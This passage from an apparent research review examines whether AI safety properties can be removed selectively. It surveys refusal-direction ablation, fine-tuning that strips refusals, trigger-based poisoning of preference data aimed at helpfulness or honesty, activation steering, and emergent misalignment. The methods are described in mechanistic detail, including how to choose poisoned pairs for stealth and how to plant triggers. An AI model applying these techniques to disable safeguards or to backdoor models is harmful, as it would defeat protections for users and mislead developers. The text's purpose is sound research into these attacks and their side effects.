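Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, measured such overlaps in a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. He calculated directions for abilities such as logic and coding in the same way as the refusal direction, by contrasting two sets of prompts. The cosine with the refusal direction was about −0.22 for logic and 0.18 for coding. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, similarly compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of acceptable ones in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.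 The table applies the formula to their figures and to the cosines already mentioned.

| Compared with the refusal direction | Cosine | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (Zhao and colleagues) | About 0.1 | About 1% |
| Coding (Cristofano) | 0.18 | 3.2% |
| Logic (Cristofano) | −0.22 | 4.8% |
| Over-refusal (Maskey and colleagues) | 0.41 | 16.8% |
| Other kinds of refusal (Joad and colleagues) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 16% to 36% |

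The figures come from different models, so small differences between rows mean little. The pattern fits the premise, because abilities overlap with the refusal direction much less than other kinds of refusal do. But the overlaps with logic and coding are far larger than expected by chance. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1, a random direction would lose only about 0.02% of its squared length on average. Some of the measured overlap may be noise, since Cristofano typically used only 10 to 15 prompts on each side to find each ability's direction.

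Behavioural tests also show small changes on average. When Maskey and colleagues erased the refusal direction from Llama 3.1, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered all the harmless ones. It was therefore still willing to help, but refusal rates don't measure how good its answers were. Arditi and colleagues ran four benchmarks on their edited models. The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family. ARC tests science, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA uses questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

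| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Arditi and colleagues report that, apart from Yi 34B and one smaller Qwen model, every score lay within the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score. This is a lenient standard for showing that nothing changed. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so Gemma's interval extends about 3.3 points either side, and a 3-point loss would fall within it.

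The MMLU results are more convincing because that test has about 14,000 questions. If the edit changed as many individual answers as compression typically did in Singh's tests, the 90% interval for each model's change in score would extend about half a point either side. All five models would then pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points, though Yi would only just pass. Nobody set that margin beforehand, but it is reasonable, and on general knowledge these edits meet it or come close.

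TruthfulQA is the exception, since every model in the table lost accuracy on it. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. If so, the loss is limited to requests on the border between ordinary and harmful. It would still count as a side effect if the researcher had chosen truthfulness as a property to preserve.

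### Why a small overlap can still change behaviour

The formula gives the share of a direction that an edit removes, but the effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use that share. Suppose a later layer computes a score by adding the length of the part of $v$ perpendicular to $r$ to ten times the length of the part along $r$. With a cosine of 0.22, the perpendicular part has length 0.98, so the score before the edit is $0.98+10\times0.22=3.18$. The edit removes the part along $r$, which is only 5% of the squared length of $v$, and the score falls by 69% to 0.98.

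Small losses can grow in a real network in several ways. The edit applies at every layer, so each layer receives input that earlier edits have altered. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so a slight change in probabilities can lead it to choose a different word, which affects everything it writes afterward. The cosines also describe differences between average activations, not whole activations. If the activations for ordinary prompts all contain a fixed amount of the refusal direction, later layers may depend on it. Erasing it would then disturb every task, even if no ability's direction overlapped with the refusal direction.

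In Cristofano's results, the side effects of ablating the refusal direction vary between models. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3, ablation cut the refusal rate on his test set from 83.3% to zero, but raised perplexity on ordinary text from 7.27 to 8.83. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. The rise of more than 20% is large given that the model's logic direction should have lost only about 5% and its coding direction about 3%. In a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the same kind of edit cut refusals from 95.5% to zero and raised perplexity only from 20.73 to 20.78.

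Cristofano attributes the damage to overlap between the refusal direction and the abilities he wanted to protect. When he removed the overlapping parts from the direction before editing Qwen3, the model still refused nothing, and its perplexity was 7.29. Its first-token probabilities moved 1/34 as far from the original's as they did after the ordinary edit. Across five models, perplexity rose by about 0.02 on average.

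This result looks like strong support for clean removal, but the reason for it is less certain. At one layer of this model, the concept directions accounted for only about 3.5% of the refusal direction. If the cleaning removed no more than that, the original and cleaned directions were about 11 degrees apart. Either a very small overlap caused most of the damage, or something else about the new procedure prevented it. The procedure also ran in several passes and adjusted the strength of the edit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cleaning.

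Perplexity is also an indirect measure of helpfulness. It reflects how well a model predicts existing text, and a model can do that well and still give users worse advice. Cristofano acknowledges that these measures cannot replace broader tests of behaviour.

### Retraining reaches the same end

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can remove most of its refusals without the attacker having to find the refusal direction. But a model trained to imitate those answers may have lost some of its other abilities.

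More recent work suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the method. *HarmRLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and the model's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, which had the same goal, lowered it to 66.1%. The 2.6-point gain may be partly chance, but the difference between the two methods is large.

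The reweighting formula offers one explanation. Suppose a developer trains a model with the reward $H+S$, where $H$ is helpfulness and $S$ is harmlessness, and an attacker then trains it again with the reward $-S$ and the same $\beta$. The second round multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(-S/\beta)$, apart from rescaling, so in the ideal case the harmlessness factor cancels and the helpfulness factor remains. Real training falls short of that ideal, but reinforcement learning of this kind changes the probabilities of responses the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate answers from elsewhere, including their style and mistakes, so it can damage other abilities in more ways.

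Attackers also need less data than before. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt weakened a model's safety, and that the effect spread to other categories of harm. This spread makes more sense if the categories share one mechanism for refusing than if the model learned to refuse each kind of harmful request separately. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were similar across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions differed more, which fits this explanation. A change to the shared mechanism would affect every category, even if the model still distinguished between them.

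Experiments suggest that retraining does not work by disabling the same small part that the edits remove. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights most relevant to safety. After 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests when all its weights could change, and with 89% when two-thirds of them were frozen. Freezing helped much more after only 10 examples, reducing compliance from 53% to 23%. The researchers think training may create new routes around the original safety mechanism.

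Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began accepting harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. The researchers report a similar result for the representation of refusal. A retrained model may therefore keep most of what it needs to refuse harmful requests but no longer use it.

How the refusals were removed makes little difference to an attacker, but it matters for the argument. Retraining is separate evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep its abilities, but it does not confirm that refusal depends on one small part of the model. Compliance alone does not measure side effects, since the two versions of Llama 3 differed in accuracy by almost 15 points. Editing and fine-tuning may also differ in what else they change.

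### Whether newer models resist

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have since made refusal harder to remove. One editing method's creator has reported that direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of open models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited every model with the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far its first-token probabilities could move, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts it still refused. Of these prompts, 44 were identical or very similar to prompts in the dataset he used for the search.

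The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based figures are averages over three or four variants. The other method fits changes to the weights by optimization instead of using a direction.

| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits | Optimized edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
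| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer models refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than their predecessors. The OLMo pair showed the clearest resistance. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often, but after one variant of the edit, the older model still refused 3.6% of prompts and the newer one 65.0%. The optimized edit worked about equally well on both, so the newer model was resistant to that one variant, not to removal in general.

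The other pairs are harder to interpret. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model refused more after editing, but it had also refused more before. In the Gemma pair, the increase came entirely from prompts asking for malicious code. On the four public prompt sets, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 6.8 points lower than the older one's.

Chance also had a large effect. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models with a different random starting point, the remaining refusals changed by a median of 9.4 points, and the optimized edit's increase of 14.2 points disappeared. Only the OLMo increase exceeded this kind of variation by both of his estimates. Each pair also differs in architecture and training, and sometimes in size, so even that result can't show that better safety training caused the increase.

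Young's refusal rates also came from a limited search. He tested eight edited models published by other people, and four refused less than his best version of the same model. One edit of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 10.8% for his best version, and one of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0%. The edited models' average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming stayed within one point of the originals'. These are among the strongest examples of removing refusals with little loss of capability, and they involve recent models, including one that had seemed resistant.

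These results do not fully show that harmlessness can be removed alone, for two reasons. In Young's main study, when the edited models did not refuse, a classifier judged only about three-quarters of their responses to be harmful, and the rest were presumably evasive, incomplete or harmless. The capability tests also did not measure honesty or how well the models handled requests without a single right answer.

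The scores of Young's own 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on the same tests, so most losses were small. But the limit on first-token changes was not what kept them small, since the shift in a model's first-token probabilities did not correlate with its loss of capability (−0.03). A measure covering whole answers correlated more strongly with that loss (−0.48).

The worst losses came from an attempt to make the edit more complete. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a rescaling step after the edited matrices restores part of the erased direction to the residual stream. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, refusals fell further in all four models. In Gemma-4-31B they fell by another 19.9 points, but average capability also fell by 21.4 points, with a 53-point drop on a programming test, even though the model's first-token probabilities had stayed within the limit.

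## Attacks aimed at honesty, truthfulness or helpfulness

Refusal may be unusually easy to attack because so much of it depends on a small part of the model. Honesty and helpfulness may have no such part for an attacker to remove. Attacks on them therefore test whether an attacker can break a value other than harmlessness while leaving the rest intact. The main evidence comes from attacks on preference data, which work even if the attacker doesn't know where the model stores a property.

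### How mislabelled pairs lower one property

An attacker can swap the labels on some preference pairs to train the model to prefer worse responses. By itself this is inefficient, because the correct pairs outnumber the swapped ones. If the attacker swaps 5% of a set of otherwise identical comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model still learns that people prefer the better response 95% of the time.

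An attacker can remove the contradiction by adding a trigger phrase to the prompts with swapped labels. The pairs then favour the worse response when the phrase is present and the better one otherwise. The model can fit both kinds of pair by learning two rules and using the phrase to choose between them. In the reweighting formula, the same question has one reward with the phrase and another without it.

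*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks with and without a trigger on models with about 7 billion parameters. Swapping randomly chosen pairs with a trigger did more damage than swapping carefully chosen pairs without one. A lower $\beta$ made models more vulnerable, as the formula predicts. The paper measured only harmfulness, so its results don't show what happened to other values.

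To lower a single property, the attacker needs pairs of responses that differ mainly in that property. Fu and colleagues took such pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They chose pairs with similar overall quality but very different ratings on the target property, and marked the response with the lower target rating as the better one. The table compares the two responses in these pairs, with the overall rating taken as the sum of the four, an assumption that fits the paper's numbers.

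| Target property | Target rating, rejected → preferred | Other three ratings combined | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.34 → 2.43 | 10.01 → 11.72 | 230 → 163 |
| Instruction following | 4.53 → 2.09 | 8.96 → 11.02 | 173 → 178 |
| Truthfulness | 4.88 → 2.59 | 8.44 → 10.55 | 155 → 205 |
| Honesty | 4.41 → 2.10 | 8.85 → 10.80 | 163 → 174 |

Because the two responses in each pair nearly tie overall, the one that is worse on the target property must be better on the others. A model trained on these pairs could learn to be less honest, or to be better at everything except honesty. The attack may therefore improve the other properties, and a two-sided margin would count a large improvement as a side effect.

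### Results for 22 models

Fu and colleagues tested 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They altered 5% of the preference pairs, trained each model by direct preference optimization, and attacked each of the four properties separately. For a property $d$ with average ArmoRM score $r_d$, attack success (AS) and the stealthiness score (SS) are

$$\text{AS}=r_d^{\text{clean}}-r_d^{\text{trigger}},\qquad \text{SS}=1-\big|r_d^{\text{no-trigger}}-r_d^{\text{clean}}\big|.$$

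The clean score comes from a model trained the same way on unaltered data. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with all scores multiplied by 100 as in the paper. The last column is the average drop across the 22 models.

| Target property | Clean | With trigger | Drop | Change without trigger | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.7 | 15.8 | 48.0 | 0.7 | 42.8 |
| Instruction following | 66.9 | 20.0 | 46.9 | 0.1 | 36.9 |
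| Truthfulness | 71.4 | 56.8 | 14.6 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| Honesty | 71.0 | 64.1 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

With the trigger present, Llama-3-8B lost three-quarters of its helpfulness score but only a tenth of its honesty score. Honesty fell least in all 22 models, and truthfulness fell second least.

Shorter answers may explain some of the loss of helpfulness, since the less helpful responses in the altered pairs were about 30% shorter and reward models can favour longer answers. But length can't explain all of it, because the two responses in the instruction-following pairs were almost equally long, yet the instruction-following score fell nearly as far.

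Larger models were not safer in the Qwen-2.5 family, where the average drop over the four properties rose from 16.3 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33.5 at 32 billion. For helpfulness, this is partly because larger models started with higher scores. The smallest model and the 14-billion-parameter model lost similar shares of their clean helpfulness scores, 78% and 82%. For truthfulness, the shares were further apart, at 4% and 26%.

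The researchers also attacked Llama 2 7B using HH-RLHF. Helpfulness fell by 37.2 points and harmlessness by 22.7. These figures come from different ArmoRM ratings that may not share a scale, so the smaller drop in harmlessness doesn't show that it is harder to break.

The helpfulness attack was also much less stealthy on this dataset. Without the trigger, the model's helpfulness score changed by 12.3 points, compared with 0.2 when the same model was trained on UltraFeedback. Four other methods of preference training gave changes of 8.5 to 21.4 points. These figures are absolute values, so they don't show whether the model became more or less helpful. The harmlessness attack changed the harmlessness score by only 0.7 points without the trigger.

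Even on UltraFeedback, phrases other than the exact trigger can set off the behaviour despite a high stealthiness score. Six paraphrases of the trigger lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 2.4 to 19.2 points. The trigger was an everyday question, so an innocent user could easily write something similar and get a worse answer.

A filter that screens responses for unsafe content hardly reduced the damage, and helpfulness still fell by 47.5 points. Useless answers contain nothing unsafe, so a company that monitors its model only for harmful output could miss this attack. Keeping only the 10% of the preference data that scored highest for instruction following reduced the drop to 8.4 points.

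### Why honesty moved so little

Fu and colleagues conclude that honesty and truthfulness are more resilient than the other two properties. The two responses in each honesty pair differed by 2.31 rating points on average, compared with 1.91 in the helpfulness pairs, so the altered labels do not explain the result. Either the models resisted learning from the honesty pairs, or they did learn and ArmoRM's scores barely reflected the change.

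ArmoRM may not measure honesty reliably. Honesty as Yang and colleagues define it depends on the model's knowledge, but a reward model's only input is the prompt and the response, where a confident fabrication can look the same as a confident statement of fact.

The altered pairs may also have taught the model something other than dishonesty. In one pair, a user asks for a summary of a hypothetical book. The response with the lowest honesty rating makes up a plot, while the one with the highest warns that no such book exists. Because the user had asked for something made up, a model trained on this pair might only learn to leave out needless disclaimers. Most test prompts would give it little chance to show this change, and ArmoRM might not lower its score for leaving them out.

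ArmoRM's honesty scores vary between models, from 42.1 for the clean version of OLMo-1B to 73.4 for Qwen-2.5-14B. But for every clean model listed, the honesty score was within 1.4 points of the truthfulness score, so both may mostly reflect how good the answers are overall.

Some of the measured drop in honesty was real. Filtering the preference data reduced Llama-3-8B's loss from 6.9 points to 0.2, which would be unlikely if the loss were just noise. In other models, the effect was too small to interpret. For example, Yi-1.5-6B's honesty score fell by 0.2 points with the trigger but changed by 3.2 points without it.

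Even if the models did resist, they may have resisted only this kind of attack. When Fu and colleagues tried to make Phi-2 mention brands or political topics by altering its preference data, the model seemed almost immune, and the attacks had an average success rate of 3.6%. When they altered the supervised fine-tuning data instead, the rate rose to 86.4%. Attacks on honesty could follow the same pattern, but the paper reports no such test for them.

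Poor measurement seems at least as likely an explanation as resistance. Researchers could check whether the trigger makes the model more likely to claim knowledge it lacks, using Yang and colleagues' method of estimating what a model knows.

### Whether the other properties survived

The large drops in helpfulness show that the attack damaged the property it targeted, but not that it left the other properties intact. Stealthiness scores can't show this either, and the paper's appendices give no scores that are clearly for untargeted properties. ArmoRM can rate a response on all four properties, so the researchers could have obtained these scores from the responses they already had.

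Helpfulness and instruction following overlap so much that an attack on one very probably damages the other. Answers that score 16 out of 100 for helpfulness are very unlikely to follow the user's instructions well. The model might remain honest, since a short and useless answer can still be honest.

One experiment, which used a statement of the current year as the trigger, comes close to testing whether an attack on one property also damages another. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27, and its truthfulness score fell from about 71 to between 58 and 62. The effect also carried over to later years that were not in the altered data. The drops show a side effect only if both scores come from the same poisoned model, and the paper does not specify whether they do.

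Fu and colleagues measured side effects for the attack that inserts brands and political topics. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' responses to 100 prompts with the preferred responses in the original data. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, averaged over four attacks.

| Model | Attack success | Helpfulness, clean → poisoned | Harmlessness, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
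| Phi-2 | 3.6% | 63% → 69% | 64% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% | 71% → 53% | 56% → 49% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.9% | 58% → 38% | 63% → 45% |

The more vulnerable models also lost more helpfulness and harmlessness, so a stronger attack seems to have larger side effects. But the pattern is weaker within a single model. One attack made a brand appear in only about 6% more of Llama-3-8B's responses, yet the model's helpfulness win rate fell from 71% to 56%. An attack that worked 86% of the time caused a similar drop, to 54%. When the judge compared poisoned and clean models directly, the poisoned Llama won 28% of the helpfulness comparisons and the poisoned Qwen 32%, which reverses the two models' order. Each win rate is based on 100 prompts, so it is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way.

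Some of this damage is inherent in the attack's goal. In one altered example, a user who owns guns talks about killing someone, and the response suggests visiting Starbucks for a good cup of coffee. Any attack that makes a model respond like this must also make its answers less helpful. Attacks on honesty or truthfulness don't require this loss of helpfulness on most prompts, so their effects could be more limited to the targeted value than these results suggest, but they could also be less limited.

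### Earlier attacks with other targets

An earlier attack on preference data targeted the length of answers, which seems easy to separate from their quality. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) swapped 5% of the harmlessness labels used to train a reward model for Llama 7B. Their method, RankPoison, favours pairs of answers that differ greatly in length and avoids those that matter most for safety. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens.

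GPT-4 rated the two models equally helpful on 70.6% of the questions, the poisoned model higher on 17.8%, and the clean model higher on 11.6%. The rating prompt included level of detail as a criterion alongside helpfulness, which may have favoured longer answers. Since the attack aimed to make answers longer, these ratings were not well suited to detecting a loss of helpfulness.

Harmlessness may have declined more. The share of harmful answers rose by a third, from 7.4% to 9.9%, though Wang and colleagues describe the safety performance as good. Swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 13.7%. When the researchers dropped the step that protects safety, answers grew to 116 tokens and the harmful share reached 16.7%. Again, a stronger effect on the target brought larger side effects unless the attacker selected the pairs carefully.

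One version of the attack used a trigger and should have had no effect on prompts without it. But harmful answers to those prompts rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, while harmful answers to prompts with the trigger rose only from 1.9% to 2.6%. Testing only prompts with the trigger would have missed most of the increase.

In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) targeted four values separately by adding a vector to a model's activations while it ran. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat on open-ended prompts.

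| Target | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Answers both true and informative | 65.5% | 55.3% |
| Toxicity | Toxic responses | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| Bias | Average sentiment towards the people or groups described | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Harmfulness | Refusals of harmful requests | 75.6% | 48.3% |

Wang and Shu attacked four targets but scored each attack only on the benchmark for its own target. The toxicity vector might also have made the model less truthful, and this table would not show it. The study is therefore limited evidence that an attacker can choose which value to break.

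The attacks on toxicity and harmfulness apparently both worked by stopping refusals. The shares of refusals and toxic responses add up to 100% both before and after the toxicity attack, so every response that was not a refusal counted as toxic.

The truthfulness score requires answers to be informative as well as true, so it can fall even if a model's answers are no less true. When the researchers gave another model, Vicuna, a choice between two answers, its score fell from 25% to 8%. The share of informative answers fell from 55% to 8%, which is enough to explain the low score. The attack on truthfulness therefore worked mainly by making Vicuna less helpful. Wang and Shu also found that some harmful outputs were of poor quality, and suggested that steering may reduce a model's overall usefulness.

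An attacker can also select preference pairs by topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a training platform that secretly finds a customer's preference pairs about a chosen topic and swaps their labels. The example topic was hate speech, which appeared in a quarter of the 6,192 pairs. Swapping all of those labels reduced one small reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 65.7% to 59.1%.

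This is close to what a perfectly local attack would do. If the reward model had reversed its judgement on a quarter of the test pairs and kept it on the rest, its accuracy would have been about 58%. This estimate assumes that the test pairs contained the same share of hate speech and the clean model was equally accurate on hate speech and other pairs. A second reward model's accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 63.4%, so it had learned the reversal less completely. Entezami and Naseh then trained language models with fewer than a billion parameters on the altered rewards. They judged the results by a single reward score, which cannot distinguish a loss of harmlessness from a general decline in quality.

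### Making a model refuse too much

An attacker can make a model less helpful by causing it to refuse acceptable requests. According to Wang and colleagues, AutoPoison, a 2023 method for altering instruction-tuning data, can cause over-refusal with a small share of poisoned examples. An attacker could in principle do the same with preference data by labeling refusals of ordinary requests as the better responses.

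The reweighting formula suggests that such an attack need not reduce harmlessness. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the starting model is equally likely to answer an ordinary question ($H=2$) or refuse it ($H=0$). Normal training makes it answer 88% of the time. If poisoned data adds 4 points to the reward for refusing when a trigger is present, the model answers only 12% of the time when it sees the trigger, and its mean helpfulness falls from 1.76 to 0.24. Both responses are harmless, so harmlessness on this prompt does not change. On a dangerous prompt, the same bonus raises harmlessness by making refusal more likely.

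A model that refuses every request is unhelpful but does no direct harm, so it is easy to remove helpfulness and keep harmlessness in this extreme sense. Arditi and colleagues pushed models towards this extreme by adding the refusal direction to their activations. That might be enough for an attacker who wanted to disrupt a company's service.

An attack that makes a model refuse most questions would not count as a selective break if the researcher had included knowledge or mathematics among the properties to preserve. A refused test question counts as wrong, so those scores would fall sharply even if the model could still solve every problem. To distinguish lost ability from refusal, researchers would need to report how often the model answers and, separately, how accurate its answers are. They would also need to compare those answers with the original model's answers to the same questions,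 because a model that refuses only hard questions would otherwise seem to have improved.

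## What else changes when harmlessness is removed

Most attack studies measure the property under attack and one or two others, so the evidence on side effects is spread across many experiments. In the broadest comparison, a researcher ran two very different attacks on the same models, then tested their knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and skill at harmful tasks.

### Two attacks on the same six models

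Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed refusals from six open models in two ways. One was directional ablation, which edits the weights so that they no longer add anything along the model's refusal direction. The other was fine-tuning on a mix of 98% book text and 2% harmful examples. Three of the models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and the other three are their non-reasoning counterparts.

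The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused and the average percentage drop in its scores on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

| Model | Refusals: original | Ablated | Fine-tuned | Score loss: ablated | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 38.7% | 24.6% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 9.9% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
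| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 22.4% | 50.8% | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 70.6% | 34.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 26.2% | 21.7% | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 5.5% | 14.9% |

The average loss was 2.2% after ablation and 13.4% after fine-tuning. Ablation removed more refusals in three models and fine-tuning removed more in three others, so fine-tuning's greater damage was not due to removing more harmlessness.

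Llama-3.1-8B shows the contrast most clearly. The last two rows of the next table are error rates, so lower is better.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | Ablated | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 98.4% | 9.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79.9% | 80.3% | 30.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-C) | 53.7% | 53.7% | 43.2% |
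| Errors on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 53.8% | 56.6% | 64.0% |
| Summaries with factual errors (TofuEval) | 54.7% | 43.3% | 96.7% |

Ablation removed nine-tenths of the refusals, and none of the seven benchmark scores changed by as much as half a point. Fine-tuning removed fewer refusals, and the model lost most of its ability to follow precise instructions. But the ablated Llama would still fail a strict test of selectivity that allowed each property to worsen by at most two points, because its TruthfulQA errors rose by 2.8 points. IFEval also has only about 540 prompts, too few to rule out a two-point loss in instruction following.

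Ablation reduced the reasoning models' ability by 4.0% on average, compared with 0.3% for their non-reasoning counterparts. It also removed a smaller share of their refusals, so a more thorough attack doesn't explain the extra damage. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still refused 70.6% of harmful requests after ablation, yet it lost more of its ability than it did under fine-tuning. Halloran adapted code written for ordinary chat models with few changes, and the direction it found may have been a poor match for how reasoning models refuse.

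The pairs are not perfectly matched either. Halloran counts Qwen2.5-14B as instruction-tuned, but the name he lists belongs to the base model, which would explain why the model followed only 54.6% of the instructions before any attack.

The losses in the reasoning models were uneven. After ablation, the larger Qwen fell from 78.1% to 69.2% on easy science questions but rose from 73.5% to 76.5% on instruction following, so a researcher who tested only instruction following would have missed the loss.

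### Whether the book text did the damage

Halloran concludes that this kind of fine-tuning produces poor assistants for malicious users. His results support that for the data mix he used, but they don't show that the harmful examples caused the damage. The models were trained on 49 passages of book text for every harmful example, and training a chat model mostly to continue books may make it worse at following instructions even without harmful examples. This would also fit the fine-tuned Llama's summaries, which got facts wrong 96.7% of the time, since a model trained to continue stories might well invent details about a meeting.

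Halloran does not report the obvious control, which is to fine-tune the same models on the book text alone. If instruction following fell to about 31% again, the loss would have nothing to do with harmlessness. In a later experiment, the closest to this control, he fine-tuned the ablated models on ordinary instructions and answers. Their refusals partly returned, and their general helpfulness did not fall drastically. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause a drastic loss of helpfulness, but this experiment also changed the data, the training settings and the starting model.

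Other studies give reasons to suspect both parts of the training mix. In *HarmRLVR*, supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 12 points, so imitating harmful answers can do damage even without book text. But some of the lost refusals in Halloran's models may be due to the harmless part of the mix.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, compared their attack, which uses no harmful examples, with a control: plain fine-tuning on the same harmless data. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning cut the share of safe responses from 78.9% to 34.8% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 94.4% to 88.5% on another. The attack cut them to 13.6% and 33.7%. A study without this control, or with only one set of requests, could greatly overestimate or underestimate an attack's effect.

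Guo and colleagues also measured how well the attacked models wrote database queries. This ability fell less than safety did. The Gemma 2 models kept nearly all of it, while GPT-oss lost a substantial part. Losses were greater on more complex tasks such as mathematics. They add that harmful answers don't need advanced reasoning, so a weakened model can still be dangerous. This applies to insults and simple scams, but much less to harmful tasks that require many correct steps.

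### Honesty and hallucination

A model hallucinates when it presents invented or false information as fact. Halloran used two tests for this and got opposite results for ablation. Errors on TruthfulQA rose by an average of 3.6 points after ablation and 8.9 points after fine-tuning. On TofuEval, which asks for summaries of city council meetings, the share of summaries with factual errors fell by 1.7 points after ablation and rose by 41.2 points after fine-tuning.

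Errors on TruthfulQA rose slightly in all six ablated models, in line with the losses that Arditi and colleagues found. They suspected that the losses occur because the test comes close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The council meetings offer a rough check on this explanation, since they are far from such subjects, and ablation caused no general rise in errors on them.

The two tests also require different skills, so the subject may not be the only reason. A summary has to agree with a text the model has just read, while TruthfulQA depends on what the model learned in training. Halloran scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice, so a higher error rate means the model favoured more of the false answers it was offered, without having to make anything up. TofuEval has only 150 tasks, so chance could explain most of the changes after ablation, though probably not all of the 11-point improvement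 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The loss of truthfulness does not seem to follow directly from refusing less. In the reasoning models, ablation removed relatively few refusals, yet TruthfulQA errors rose by 4.8 points on average, twice as much as in their counterparts. If ablation disturbs the reasoning models more in general, that would explain both the larger rise in errors and their lower benchmark scores.

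None of these figures measures honesty in Yang and colleagues' sense, which depends on what the model knows. An ablated model might give false answers because it has lost some of its knowledge, or because it has become less likely to express doubt. Yang and colleagues' method of estimating a model's knowledge could help distinguish these explanations. The second is plausible because Joad and colleagues found that erasing the direction for safety refusals also removed some refusals of requests that were too vague or impossible to fulfil.

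Ablation can also change judgements that involve no refusal. Young cites an experiment in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task the original models never refused. A user who asks such a model whether a business plan is sound could get worse advice without noticing.

### When narrow training spreads to other values

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

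How often it happens depends heavily on the questions. For the insecure-code model, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares a rate of 20% with a rate of 6% on 48 preregistered questions, and suggests that the selection of questions explains the gap.

Betley and colleagues also found that a model trained to comply with harmful requests showed much less malice on other subjects than this model did. OpenAI has since measured something similar in a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. The company filtered refusals and safety-related requests out of the data and rewarded the model for answering everything. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) classed 7% of this helpful-only model's answers as misaligned. These answers were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general misalignment across the other questions.

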